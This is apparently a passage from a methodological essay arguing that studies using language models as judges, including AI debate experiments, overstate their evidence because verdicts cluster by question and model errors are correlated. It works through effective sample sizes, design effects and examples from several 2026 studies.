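Using AI judges increases the number of decisions but doesn't necessarily solve the problem of sample size. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from language models. All of the model decisions concerned the same 100 pairs of statements, so the study contains much less independent evidence than the total suggests.

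In one experiment, seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. Across 2,772 individual verdicts, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% during the discussion. If every verdict were independent, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.000002. Carro and colleagues instead treated verdicts from the same debate topic as a cluster, which gave p = 0.018, or 0.13 after correcting for multiple tests.

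Collecting more verdicts on the same questions soon stops helping much. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on average, but its chance of being right varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. One verdict on each of 100 questions gives a standard error of 4.6 points. Ten verdicts on each reduce it to 3.2, and more verdicts cannot bring it below 3.0. One verdict on each of 1,000 questions, the same total, gives 1.4. If the judge is a model that always produces its most likely answer, repeated verdicts may add nothing. When researchers compare two protocols, testing both on the same questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the effect of a protocol also varies between questions.

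Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the truth. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Dividing the nine judges by the design effect gives

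effective number of judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent judges. The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than the best single model (71.8%). When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may come from sentences that people disagreed about, but Kohli found a similar effective number of judges, 2.0, when models compared pairs of chatbot responses.

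Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show how treating correlated votes as independent can change a study's conclusion. Their ten judges, made up of five open models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5 independent judges. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred the better responses. For one category of questions, they found a significant result in 79% of samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each response pair as one observation.

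More capable judges may not be more independent. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which each judged 91% to 93% of pairs correctly. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, did find a lower correlation across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). The 21 combinations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

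To measure how well one particular model judges debates, an experimenter needs only enough questions. A claim about weak AI judges in general also requires testing more models, because each model is then one observation. Carro and colleagues found that debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate and Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, though the decrease was not significant. Testing only one of these models, on any number of questions, would have given a misleading picture of the other.

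Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their explanation of when debate helps, which rests on five pairs of models, a very small sample for a general rule. Even if debate had helped all five pairs, a two-sided test that counts only the direction of each result would give p = 0.06, however many verdicts each pair contributed.
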